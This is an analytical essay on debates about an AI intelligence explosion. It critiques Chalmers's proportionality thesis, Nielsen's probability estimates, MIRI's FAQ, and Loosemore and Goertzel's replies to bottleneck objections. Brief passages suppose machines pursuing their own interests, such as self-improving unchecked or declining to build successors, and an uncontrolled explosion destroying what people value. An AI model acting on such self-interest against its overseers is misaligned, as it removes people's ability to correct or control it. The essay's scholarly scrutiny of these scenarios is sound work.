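People already create human-level intelligence by having children. Chalmers says this method is not obviously extendible, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Programming is different because nearly every program ever written has turned out to be improvable. He expects the same of machine learning, where developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, and of artificial evolution, where they breed programs by variation and selection. An opponent would have to say either that people happen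 to be as intelligent as anything can be or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level, and both coincidences seem unlikely.

However, there is a gap between this step and the previous one, because brain emulation is not an extendible method either. A more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain it copies. So the method Chalmers relies on to show that AI is possible does not directly support the claim that AI will soon be surpassed. He sees the difficulty and answers that emulated researchers on fast hardware could look for an extendible method, or that people could study emulations and modify them. That is plausible, but it replaces a nearly automatic step with a research programme of unknown length. In a commentary for the symposium, Prinz (2012) gives faster brain simulations as an example of extending the method, but Chalmers excludes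 gains in speed alone.

The history of AI since 2010 supports the extension premise. Developers have made their most capable systems by machine learning, one of the methods Chalmers thought extendible, and have improved them repeatedly with larger networks and longer training. This doesn't prove that the same methods will keep improving systems beyond the human level, but it makes emulation look less likely to be how machines get there.

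The AI researcher Drew McDermott denied that extendible methods exist. In the report *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott (2012) claims that there are none in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. If P equals NP, a computer that can quickly check a solution to a problem can always find one quickly too, but most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP. In the symposium, McDermott argued more generally that no method can be extended without limit.

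Chalmers answered that his argument doesn't need unlimited extension. A small improvement is enough to get from AI to AI+, and the more intelligent systems would then find new methods. This answers the theorem-based objection as it applies to the extension premise. Some people are far better at mathematics than others, whether or not P equals NP, so the theorem can hardly rule out a machine somewhat better than the best mathematicians.

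### The proportionality thesis

Good's argument comes in at the step from AI+ to AI++, and Chalmers turns it into a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ AI₁, call its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine, AIₙ₊₁, is by definition one that AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. Then:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
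2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, it will create an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If the series never ends, the machines in it will eventually reach AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, there will be AI++.

The claim that each machine will create the next depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that AI₁ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator. The thesis implies that the best machine AI₁ can design is 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its creator could design. If AI₁ was the best its creator could design, AI₂ is 10 per cent more intelligent than AI₁, and so on. Chalmers suggests a hundred times human intelligence as a possible threshold for AI++, and steady gains of 10 per cent would pass it in the forty-ninth generation.

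He also describes how the induction could fail. If the gains halve with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Even if each generation also took half as long as the last, so that infinitely many could pass in a few years, the machines would remain below that limit.

Much depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later one is a fixed fraction of the one before, the limits are:

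| Each gain as a share of the previous gain | Highest intelligence, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.21 |
| 90 per cent | 2.65 |
| 98 per cent | about 131 |
| 100 per cent | no limit |

If each gain is only 2 per cent smaller than the last, the machines pass a hundredfold increase after about 144 generations. The proportionality thesis is therefore stronger than Chalmers needs, and he allows that it might hold only for certain kinds of system and a limited number of generations. Diminishing returns defeat his conclusion only if they are steep, and the definition of intelligence does not settle whether they are.

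Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, the ways self-amplification might fail. He still expects the gains, if anything, to grow, because machines 10 per cent more able would make many kinds of intellectual breakthroughs. He gives the example of Turing, who was not vastly more able than an average person but designed a computer, whereas the average person designs nothing of importance.

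The example is weak because it shows that a small difference between designers can make a large difference to their designs, while the thesis is about designs that are themselves better designers. Turing's computers could not design anything as well as Turing could. The philosopher David Thorstad has also objected that a single case is no evidence of sustained growth. Chalmers falls back on the claim that a limited gain in intelligence would still have some of the effects of an explosion if it came with a large gain in speed.

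In the symposium, McDermott called the argument unsound because the gains from one machine to the next could keep shrinking. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked δ, because the definitions require every new machine to beat its creator by at least that much, so a series of ever-smaller gains doesn't qualify. This is logically correct. But if the second gain is only half the first, no machine ever meets the definition of AI₂, and the claim that each machine will create the next is false from the first step. The definition makes the argument valid but leaves the same doubt about whether that claim is true. Chalmers accepts that one can still question the claim, and this objection holds up better than any other in the symposium.

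The AI researcher Igor Aleksander came closest to making this objection. According to Awret's summary of his commentary, Aleksander argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity, and that building a machine that designs as well as its makers is much harder than Chalmers imagines. Chalmers replies to two of Aleksander's other points, that human-level AI is far off and that designers would first need complete knowledge of their own minds. As Chalmers says, machine learning and artificial evolution don't require such knowledge, but he doesn't answer the point about diminishing returns. Chalmers regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, and thought that the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

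A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody that tests the thesis. In it, a superteacher is someone whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers teach other teachers, a superteacher could teach even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. People have been teaching teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better teachers, and that the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. An advocate of the singularity can reply that machines have no such fixed brain. That is a real difference, but someone has to establish it as a fact about machines, because the form of the argument can't.

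### Measuring intelligence, or doing without it

The thesis also assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale where one system can be 10 per cent above another. Chalmers acknowledges that the success of his argument depends partly on the scale. Suppose that four successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, each twice as intelligent as the last. A different scale could add one point for each doubling, so that the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gains are then 100 per cent, 50 per cent and 33 per cent, and the returns appear to diminish although the machines are the same. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that fit our intuitive sense of how intelligent a system is. We can intuitively rank a mouse below a person, but intuition is little help in deciding whether one machine is 5 or 10 per cent better than another.

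Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science, heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York before the paper appeared. He complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, gave no positive reasons for the premises and left his critics with the burden of proof. When the audience asked about intelligence, Chalmers said he needed only some quantity "G" connected with other mental abilities, which Pigliucci found no clearer. Pigliucci also objected that the qualifier "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless proved untrue.

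Chalmers answers part of this. He defines all three grades, gives reasons for all three premises, and restricts defeaters to things that stop systems from using a capacity they have. If machines turned out to be unable to design better machines, that would refute his argument, and he could not excuse it as a defeater.

Chalmers uses G to stand for any self-amplifying ability. Let G(x) be the amount of the ability that a system x has, and let G′(x) be the largest amount in any system that x can create. The ability is self-amplifying if it meets two conditions. First, people can create systems that have more of it than they do, so G′ is greater than G for us. Second, for any two systems in the line that descends from us, if G is higher in one by some factor, G′ is higher in that system by at least the same factor.

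A second quantity, H, is some ability we care about, such as scientific reasoning. A large enough increase in G must always increase H, but H may grow much more slowly than G. If a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G, it takes 73 generations of 10 per cent growth in G, instead of the 49 it would take if H kept pace. Chalmers proposes programming ability as a candidate for G, since people might write a program that programs better than they do, and that program could then write a better one.

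This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that "intelligence" is too vague to support the argument. It also allows an explosion to begin earlier than the three grades suggest, because a system well below human level overall might still be good enough at improving itself. But Chalmers doesn't show that programming ability, or anything else, is self-amplifying, only that the idea is "not unreasonable". Pigliucci was wrong to suggest that the argument can't be stated clearly, but right that someone still needed to identify and measure its central quantity.

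The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise would be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter a great deal.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more damaging question about whose intelligence the argument should measure. He thought the abilities of a whole civilisation mattered more than those of any single mind. Those abilities have been growing for a very long time, so he thought no special argument about machines was needed to expect them to reach superhuman levels within centuries. Chalmers answered that known trends are too slow. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ at best. Culture and the economy did carry people as far beyond their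 ancestors as people are beyond mice, but that took about 100,000 years. Hanson expects growth to speed up sharply again, as it did with farming and industry, though two such changes are weak evidence for another.

Chalmers's answer defends the importance of his conclusion, but Hanson's point about collective ability also affects the induction. Chalmers compares a machine with "its creator" as if the creator were one mind, but a large group of researchers would build the first AI+, using tools and knowledge from earlier generations. A machine slightly more intelligent than the cleverest of them would not obviously be a better designer than the whole group. Many copies of it might be, but that argument depends on the number of copies and has to allow for the cost of running them.

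### What could stop an explosion

Chalmers summarises the conditions for a singularity as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation". Self-amplification fails if the gains run out or if no machine can exceed the human level. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution, having only recently produced people, had already come close to the highest possible intelligence.

Correlation fails if the ability that grows explosively brings few others with it. Machines might keep getting better at programming without improving at science, warfare or peacemaking. Chalmers regards this as an open question, but notes that the machines need not have every important ability themselves, since a superb designer with no scientific talent might still be able to build a superb scientist.

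Manifestation fails when machines or people could create more intelligent systems but don't. Only obstacles that cause this kind of failure are defeaters in Chalmers's sense, and he divides them into unfavourable circumstances and lack of motivation. Disasters are the clearest example of unfavourable circumstances, and he can't rule out a global war that ends technological progress.

He also puts shortages of resources here, and this is the thinnest part of the analysis. Most feedback loops in nature, he observes, end when energy or some other resource runs out. He expects foreseeable supplies of energy to suffice for many generations of AI+, and he says something similar holds for money. He doesn't discuss how long it takes to run experiments or build factories. In a footnote he adds that a shortage could count either as bad luck or as a sign that the capacity was never there, and that the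 choice won't matter much. It matters a great deal to a sceptic who expects bottlenecks, because if a shortage of chips counts as a defeater, the conclusion that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters" would remain true even if that shortage prevented superintelligence for ever.

The same gap appears in Chalmers's 2012 reply, where he argues that speed and numbers alone could bring something close to superintelligence, even if machines were already near the limit of what better algorithms can do. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved over five years in the Manhattan Project. But much of that project consisted of building plants to produce uranium and plutonium, which could not have been done in a second however fast the being thought.

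Chalmers considers lack of motivation the most likely defeater. People may not want to create machines more intelligent than themselves, or governments may forbid it. When he raised the idea of prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such machines, because a foreign power would then build them first. The machines may also be unwilling to create more intelligent successors, either because their designers made them so or because they are intelligent enough to see that it is not in their interests.

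An advocate can reply that a single AI+ with a strong wish to build successors would be enough. Chalmers agrees that it might be if it came first, but other machines might already be able to stop one that came later.

Prinz, a philosopher and one of the three mild sceptics, predicted a different defeater, based on Bostrom's simulation argument. According to that argument, advanced civilisations may run so many simulated worlds that most people who ever live are inside one. Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and we are simulations that superintelligent beings created. They would probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat to them. He added that people might destroy themselves first, through disease, weapons or environmental damage.

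Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, as scientists do, and look only at the statistics afterwards. Nobody would be watching most of these worlds, so nobody would intervene in them. Both the objection and the reply are speculative, with little evidence for either. Chalmers did not dispute the more ordinary dangers, because his conclusion holds only if no defeater occurs. Prinz could therefore be right that there will never be a singularity even if all of Chalmers's premises are true.

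Two contributors thought the subject was a distraction. McDermott thought it distracted from environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and Dennett thought it distracted from society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be less important than another and still be important. He wrote that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

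## Short guides for sceptical readers: Nielsen, Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute's FAQ

Chalmers asked sceptics which of his premises they rejected, whereas Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, wanted to know how sure they were. Intelligent people had told him with complete certainty that the singularity was nonsense, and others were just as certain that it should be one of humanity's central concerns. In a short blog post, *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen (2011) tries to work out whether anyone is entitled to that much confidence.

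### Nielsen's calculation

Nielsen takes three events from Vinge's essay and adds a time limit:

- A: within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon far surpass people.
- C: this changes the world so much that it becomes unrecognisable. C is the singularity.

He assumes that C can't happen without B, or B without A. The probability of the singularity is then

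p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

where p(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen doesn't argue for a particular value of any factor. He asks what range of values a reasonable person might hold, and multiplies the lowest values together and then the highest.

| Factor | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
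| C, given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Singularity within 100 years | 0.2% to just over 70% | about 1% to 50% |

Nielsen sets these limits because he thinks people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment he cites, people who were 100 per cent certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time. He thinks that anyone who puts p(A) at 0.01 is claiming a deep insight into how human thought differs from computation, and that nobody has one. He believes even Penrose would admit that his argument against machine intelligence is speculative. Nielsen considers 0.99 overconfident too, because some unknown physical effect might make intelligence extraordinarily hard to engineer, and because there is at least a few per cent chance that civilisation will suffer a major setback within the century.

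Nielsen therefore thinks even a determined sceptic should take the singularity seriously. Someone who chooses the lowest value every time still arrives at one chance in 500, a position Nielsen considers extreme and hard to defend.

One reader worried that this reasoning would give a respectable probability to any fanciful idea, such as teacups in the sky, just because nobody could rule it out. Nielsen replied that astronauts carry personal belongings, so a teacup may well have orbited the Earth. He said we can give a teapot orbiting Saturn a tiny probability because we know how things get there. Very few spacecraft have made the trip, engineers control their weight closely, and an extra teapot would have affected their manoeuvres. The reader said he was now somewhat less inclined to regard the singularity as "tosh".

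The reply is good, but there are other ways to justify a low probability. Nobody needs a theory of earthquakes to doubt a stranger who predicts one for next Tuesday, since such predictions nearly always fail. Another reader made a similar complaint about the singularity, calling it a secular version of religious beliefs about the end of the world. That is a fair reason to distrust any precise date, but it is a weaker objection to Nielsen, who allows a hundred years.

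### How many steps?

The most persistent objection, from an anonymous reader, was that the lower limit depends on how many steps Nielsen uses. Suppose we add a step between B and C, in which the superintelligent machines take an interest in the physical world instead of disappearing into virtual worlds of their own. If a reasonable person may give each half of the divided step a probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the range for C given B becomes 0.04 to 0.81. Dividing the step changes nothing about the world, but it lowers the minimum probability of the singularity from 0.2 to 0.04 per cent and the maximum from 73 to 66 per cent.

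If Nielsen had instead applied his limits of 0.1 and 0.9 to the singularity as a single event, a reasonable sceptic could not have put its probability below 10 per cent.

Nielsen first answered that splitting a step in two changes nothing, because the probabilities of the two new steps must multiply to give the probability of the old one. That is true, but the reader accepted the formula and was questioning the limits Nielsen set on the probabilities. If 0.1 is the lowest reasonable value for any step about which we know little, the lowest reasonable overall estimate depends heavily on how the argument is divided into steps.

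His better reply was that a long chain of low probabilities can commit a sceptic to an absurd belief. The reader had also split up event A, adding conditions such as people letting the machines run freely. Nielsen imagined four such conditions, each with a probability of 0.5. Together they have a probability of one in sixteen, so the sceptic would have to believe that, if people develop such machines, there is a more than 93 per cent chance they will keep them locked up. Hardly any important technology has stayed locked up for long. The sceptic should conclude that some of the 0.5s were too low.

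The reader gave nuclear weapons and high-precision GPS as examples of technologies that governments had restricted, and proposed a much longer chain of steps. It began with civilisation avoiding a catastrophe, and later steps included someone inventing the software, building the hardware and deciding to combine them. Nielsen objected that these numbers implied a 99 per cent probability that nobody would make proper use of a working AI even after someone had designed it. He said he had tried many such chains while preparing the post, though he hadn't spent much time on it, and could not get p(A) much below 0.1 without including an implausible step.

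Nielsen's test is sound, and anyone who multiplies probabilities should apply it. But it works here because there is a historical record of how quickly technologies spread. No comparable record exists of machines redesigning themselves, so the test is much less useful for B, the step that sceptics doubt most. The 0.2 per cent figure therefore depends on Nielsen's limits and his division of the argument into three, and should not be treated as a minimum.

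Another reader doubted that dividing the question helps. People find it hard to distinguish one chance in ten thousand from one in ten million, and they tend to hedge by avoiding extreme numbers. If they make the same kind of mistake at every step, multiplying the steps compounds it, and it might be more accurate to ask them directly how likely the singularity is. The calculation is still useful when two people disagree. If one says 2 per cent and the other 40 per cent, they can compare their three factors to find out whether they differ about building human-level AI or about what would happen next.

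### What the formula leaves out

The formula also assumes that the world can be transformed only through B. A reader objected that software minds could run faster than ours, and that anyone could copy them as easily as a program, without educating each one. Much of the impact would therefore follow even if no machine were more intelligent than a person. Hanson's economic work on machine intelligence concentrates on these effects. Nielsen agreed that a world without C, or even without B, would be remarkable.

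This could raise the estimate considerably. The lowest moderate values give 1.2 per cent, but they also imply a 16 per cent chance that people build human-level machines that never improve themselves rapidly. If those machines have a 30 per cent chance of transforming the world anyway, the total rises by 4.8 points to 6 per cent, and most of the sceptic's probability comes from a route that the formula excludes.

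Event C is unclear. When readers complained about the word "unrecognisable", Nielsen said he regretted using it, and explained that C is about the human race losing its place as the most intelligent on Earth. But B already ends with computers far more intelligent than people, so on that definition C follows almost automatically, and the widest range becomes roughly 1 to 81 per cent. The lower values for C given B make sense only if C means that the world is transformed.

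Nielsen gives no reason for those values in the post. In the comments he mentions sceptics who think superintelligent machines might have no interest in us, and others who think faster theoretical discovery would change little because a lack of theory is not the main thing holding civilisation back. He finds neither argument especially compelling. A reader who thinks such machines could cure cancer or make fusion power economical wants a higher minimum, and Nielsen is willing to accept 0.5 per cent as the lower end of the whole range.

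Two readers argued about whether energy would limit an explosion. One estimated that, if the energy came from sources other than sunlight, using a hundred times as much as people do now would warm the Earth by about a degree, and using a thousand times as much would be catastrophic. He put the limit for solar power at about a hundred times present use too, because panels can cover only so much land and convert only part of the light. The other replied that a computer of 1970 might have used 100 kilowatts to carry out 10 million instructions a second, while a current one could manage 10 billion on 100 watts, which is a million times as many instructions for the same energy. Computing can therefore grow enormously without using more power. Efficiency can't improve for ever, as the first reader had already pointed out, but a limit that far away would restrict the size of an explosion more than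 its chance of starting.

Diminishing returns came up only in passing, when a reader quoted a claim that the return on each dollar of research had been falling for fifty years. Nielsen didn't respond, though this kind of evidence could justify a low value for B. Sceptics such as Thorstad have since assembled much more of it.

Developments since 2011 have mainly affected p(A). Progress in language models has made 0.1 or 0.2 difficult to defend for a period that runs to 2111. Even in 2011, one commenter put p(A) at about 0.99, barring the destruction of civilisation, because people would surely at least have grown artificial brains by 2100. A sceptic who now puts p(A) at 0.9 and keeps Nielsen's lowest values for the other two factors gets 1.8 per cent instead of 0.2. Most of the sceptic's remaining case is then about B.

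### The Singularity Institute's FAQ

The Singularity Institute published its FAQ for newcomers in the same year. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it, according to the Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short biography from his time as the Institute's executive director. The Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the guide is now called the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, last updated in 2013. The new title fits the contents better, and AI alignment researchers no longer use the word "singularity" much, according to AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI safety.

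The FAQ begins with Good's paragraph and a list of things computers had learned to do. A 1956 program proved mathematical theorems, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and a robot called Adam formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast. The FAQ then argues that the resources for designing AI are accumulating, so people may one day build a machine that designs AI better than they do. It could then improve its own intelligence "faster and better than humans can", and repeated improvements would quickly make it vastly more intelligent than anyone.

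The examples support the first half of this argument but not the second. A machine could improve itself faster than people could improve it, even if each improvement took longer than the last. The original wording was more careful. Skeptical Science's *Singularity 101*, a sceptical blogger's post about the FAQ, quotes a version in which the loop could produce superintelligence "before losing steam". That phrase, which does not appear in the 2013 text, allows for diminishing returns but assumes that they set in late enough.

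Much of the FAQ explains how greater intelligence might come about, including through the brain emulation that Chalmers relied on. Muehlhauser suggests that an emulation could run a million times faster than the original brain and do more thinking in one second than a person does in 31 years. The figure of 31 years is too high by a factor of about a thousand, because a million seconds is less than twelve days.

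The speed is also doubtful. A reader of *Singularity FAQ*, the post that announced the guide, said many people wouldn't know such speeds were physically possible, and Muehlhauser then added that computer circuits communicate much faster than neurons. But fast circuits don't guarantee a fast emulation. Another reader recalled his 1999 computer sometimes struggling to emulate a 1990 games console in real time, even though the console's hardware was no better. Imitating a different kind of machine takes far more computing than the machine itself performs, and nobody knows how much more a brain would take.

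The guide lists predictions of when an explosion will happen, including some unwelcome to MIRI. Rodney Brooks, the head of the robot company iRobot, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought it would probably not happen this century, and 41 per cent of participants at a 2006 AI conference thought machines would never reach human level. MIRI also warns that people at another conference, who gave much earlier dates, attended because they already thought general AI was plausible in the near term.

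The predictions are about different things. A reader of the announcement complained that what Kurzweil expects in 2045 is very different from what Yudkowsky expects by 2060. Muehlhauser said he had fixed this, and the later version does describe some of the predictions more precisely. But it still presents a merger of human and artificial intelligence, the arrival of human-level machines, and an intelligence explosion as answers to the same question.

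MIRI misreports Nielsen most seriously. It says he "estimates" the probability of an intelligence explosion by 2100 at between 0.2 and about 70 per cent. Nielsen had presented that range as what various reasonable people might believe, and told a commenter that the point "wasn't to figure out what I think". The range is also for C, the transformation of the world, by 2111, whereas his widest range for an explosion would be 1 to 81 per cent. MIRI presents the bounds of reasonable disagreement as one expert's forecast, which makes the evidence look slightly better than it was.

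### The objection that the FAQ passes over

Section 2.9 of the FAQ addresses whether an intelligence explosion might never occur. Most of the answer is about whether one is possible, and it briefly repeats two of Chalmers's replies to critics. His reply to Dreyfus and Penrose is that an explosion doesn't require a classical computer, and his reply to Searle and Block is that it doesn't require a machine with a mind. MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that whether a machine can "really" think was no more interesting than whether a submarine can swim.

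The FAQ's reply to Searle and Block is enough for this purpose, but its reply to Dreyfus and Penrose supports human-level AI better than it supports an intelligence explosion. If intelligence did need some special physical process, engineers who built a device that used it might not be able to copy it like software or run it a million times faster. The FAQ relies on both copying and speed elsewhere.

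MIRI then claims that all the other people who doubt an explosion will happen within a few centuries "don't have a specific objection" and merely expect hidden obstacles to appear. This was untrue by 2013. Allen and Greaves had described their complexity brake, and Chalmers, whose paper MIRI cites in this section, had called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. A shortage of experiments or chips is a specific objection too. The section ends with nuclear war, asteroids and a stable world dictatorship, all external causes that would prevent an explosion.

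People who followed the subject knew about the omission. A draft of a related FAQ on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would have a good effect on humanity, contained much the same account of the feedback loop. One reader of the draft said his first objection to the singularity had been that each increase in intelligence might be exponentially harder to achieve than the last, so that the loop would grow slowly or soon stop. He thought the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which MIRI published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), had mostly answered this objection, but that an FAQ should address it too.

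Another reader wanted the draft to state the obvious objections and at least cite a discussion of each, since not all its readers would already be supporters. A third disagreed, saying that an FAQ provides explanations and definitions and that "counterarguments would be misplaced". That is a reasonable defence of the entry they were discussing, "What is the Singularity?", but not of one about whether the explosion might never occur.

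The draft also drew an objection to the idea that a machine would reach human level and then suddenly take off. A reader observed that people had already been using computers to help design computers for decades. If the human share of the work declines gradually, growth should speed up gradually too, and there may be no particular moment when the machines take over. The objection doesn't count against an eventual explosion, but it changes what people should expect to see beforehand.

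Skeptical Science's blogger noted that well-known sceptics had attended the Institute's Singularity Summit, where the magician James Randi had given a talk, but told his readers not to treat this as a seal of approval. He found the ideas compelling but asked whether any data supported them. The FAQ lists past achievements in AI and a range of forecasts, but neither measures how much a gain in machine intelligence helps to produce the next one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) made the case at greater length in a survey chapter.

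### A guest post for sceptics

Muehlhauser also addressed sceptics in "What Should Skeptics Believe about the Singularity?", a guest post on Chris Hallquist's blog. Many of the blog's readers already knew Muehlhauser from *Common Sense Atheism*, which he wrote before he ran MIRI. Richard Carrier, a historian who also writes about atheism, recommended the post on his own blog and quoted Hallquist's description of its purpose. Muehlhauser wanted to set out the issues clearly enough for sceptics to examine the claims with their usual methods and reach their own conclusions, not to persuade them to believe everything he did.

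This aim is more modest than the FAQ's, and it suits readers who distrust advocates. Carrier thought Muehlhauser had achieved it. He described the post as a wealth of references with a brief discussion of each, called it the one thing to read on the subject, and considered it a model for approaching speculative claims in general.

Some of Carrier's readers remained unconvinced. One, who had worked on AI for about fifteen years, said that impressive results came only under tightly controlled conditions and after much human adjustment. Siri, for example, could bring up a map but could not explain why driving off a cliff might be a bad idea. Language models can now do that easily. A programmer studying computational linguistics made an objection that has held up better. He thought AI was feasible and even probable, but expected it to improve slowly and incrementally, with no sudden leap to godlike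 knowledge. In Nielsen's terms, he gave A a high probability and B a low one.

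## Singularity Hypotheses: survey chapters printed with their critics

Muehlhauser wrote his longer survey with Anna Salamon, a colleague at the Singularity Institute, for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 book edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues that included both advocates and critics. It collected essays by computer scientists, philosophers, economists and others, with short commentaries after most of them. Vinge and Kurzweil both replied to Modis, who by then was arguing that a singularity cannot happen.

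The editors wanted a claim that scientists could test. They sent contributors fifteen questions, including what is accelerating and whether any evidence could refute the hypothesis. They admitted that accounts of the singularity disagreed even on whether it is an event or a period. They traced the idea to the American writer Henry Adams, who in the 1900s measured progress by how much coal society burned. On their account, he expected the singularity by about 2025. The editors called this remarkably close to modern forecasts, but the amount of coal burned is not evidence of when machines will think.

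### Muehlhauser and Salamon's three claims

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, defend three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will follow and produce vastly superhuman AI.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

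This is more cautious than the FAQ. If "substantial" and "good" each mean 50 per cent, the chance of an intelligence explosion is one in four.

Muehlhauser and Salamon begin their case for the first claim with reasons to distrust forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Weather forecasters give reliable probabilities because they soon find out whether it rained, but nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore list what might slow progress, such as the end of Moore's law or a shortage of easy discoveries, and what might speed it up, such as better algorithms and much larger datasets, rather than extrapolating from a single trend. They conclude that nobody should be 90 per cent confident either way about human-level AI this century. This answers the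 doubt about evidence well, and they were right to include data, which later did much to make language models possible.

They are less thorough about the second claim. They list diminishing returns as an obstacle for people trying to reach human-level AI, but hardly consider whether machines would face it afterwards.

They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments, which they call optimisation power, divided by the resources it uses. A system therefore doesn't count as intelligent merely because it has enough computing power to try every possibility. In another chapter, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm say they prefer to talk about optimisation because people associate intelligence with good qualities, while a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without being honest or modest.

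By this definition, a machine that achieves ten times as much as a person but uses a hundred times the resources is ten times as powerful and a tenth as intelligent. Machines could therefore become powerful enough to transform the world while becoming less intelligent.

Muehlhauser and Salamon list seven advantages to show that machines would surpass us. A machine can use more hardware than fits in a skull, send signals faster than neurons do, and carry out a long chain of steps in the time a brain needs for a short one. People can copy it and edit it. The copies can share goals, and the machine need not have our irrational habits.

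Most of these are reasons to expect machines to overtake people, but not to expect each improvement to make the next one come faster. Speed is an example. Suppose a machine thinks a thousand times faster than its designers, so that an improvement that would have taken them a year takes it about nine hours. If each further improvement needs ten times as much thinking as the last, the next three take nearly four days, about five weeks and a year. The machine still thinks far faster than any person, but its latest improvement took as long as the first would have taken its designers.

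Copying can lead to more copying if the copies earn or invent the means to run more of themselves, although somebody still has to make the chips. Editing fits Good's argument best, because a machine that edits its own design may get better at editing. By the definition, a thousand copies are no more intelligent than one because they use a thousand times the resources, whereas a better design can do more with the same resources.

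Muehlhauser and Salamon add that a machine would have a motive to improve itself, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. This partly answers Chalmers's worry that machines might not want successors, but a motive doesn't make the next improvement easier to find. They refer readers to Loosemore and Goertzel's essay and to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky for discussion of how fast an intelligence explosion would be and whether one system would outpace the rest.

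### Loosemore and Goertzel on bottlenecks

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel respond to seven possible limits that the futurist Anders Sandberg had posted to an email group. They assume that somebody has already built a machine with roughly human abilities that understands its own design, and they ask what could stop it from becoming 100 or 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. They would count even a century-long climb as an explosion, which makes their conclusion easier to defend than it sounds.

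Two of Sandberg's limits are slow economic growth and a lack of investment. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that a working human-level machine would attract as much money as it needed, because software and finance companies would want to use it and governments would compete to improve it. Investment in general AI was weak when they wrote, but they expected a boom like the one that financed the internet in the late 1990s. They were right about the boom, which began before a human-level machine existed.

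A more serious objection is that greater intelligence can't speed up some physical processes that experiments depend on, such as the growth of a silicon crystal. Loosemore and Goertzel answer that a more intelligent experimenter might get the same information from a quicker experiment, perhaps by working at a much smaller scale. They also point out that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of researchers, not about slow experiments. If more researchers would still speed up science, they argue, it has not yet reached the limit that experiments impose, and it would be a strange coincidence if it reached the limits set by researchers and by experiments at the same time.

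No coincidence is needed, however, because a project takes thinking time and waiting time together, and faster thinking shortens only the thinking. Even a small share of waiting matters a great deal once thinking is a thousand times faster:

| Share of a project spent waiting for experiments | How much faster the whole project becomes |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | about 10 times |
| 1 per cent | about 91 times |
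| 0.1 per cent | about 500 times |

A company that spends a tenth of its time waiting for experiments may well complain more about the cost of staff, but the waiting would limit it to a tenfold gain in speed, however fast the rest of its work became. Cleverer experiments would help, but for a thousandfold gain they would also have to become nearly a thousand times quicker. Loosemore and Goertzel conclude that a machine might produce the next 1,000 years of science in one year, but they assume that the speed of experiments does not become a significant limit, which a sceptic about bottlenecks would dispute.

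They imagine a machine that learns school physics and invents relativity within a day. The example favours their case because relativity came mostly from thinking about results physicists already had. But astronomers had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to test Einstein's theory of gravity by measuring how the Sun bends starlight.

Another possible limit is that the machine's software is too complex for it to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that it could work directly with programming tools, in ways a person cannot, or leave its software alone and move to faster hardware. They think silicon could easily carry signals a thousand times faster than neurons do. But the machine could gain that full speedup only if it started out working at the pace of neurons. Developers are more likely to reach human-level intelligence on the fastest chips they can buy, so the first such machine may already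 be using much of that advantage.

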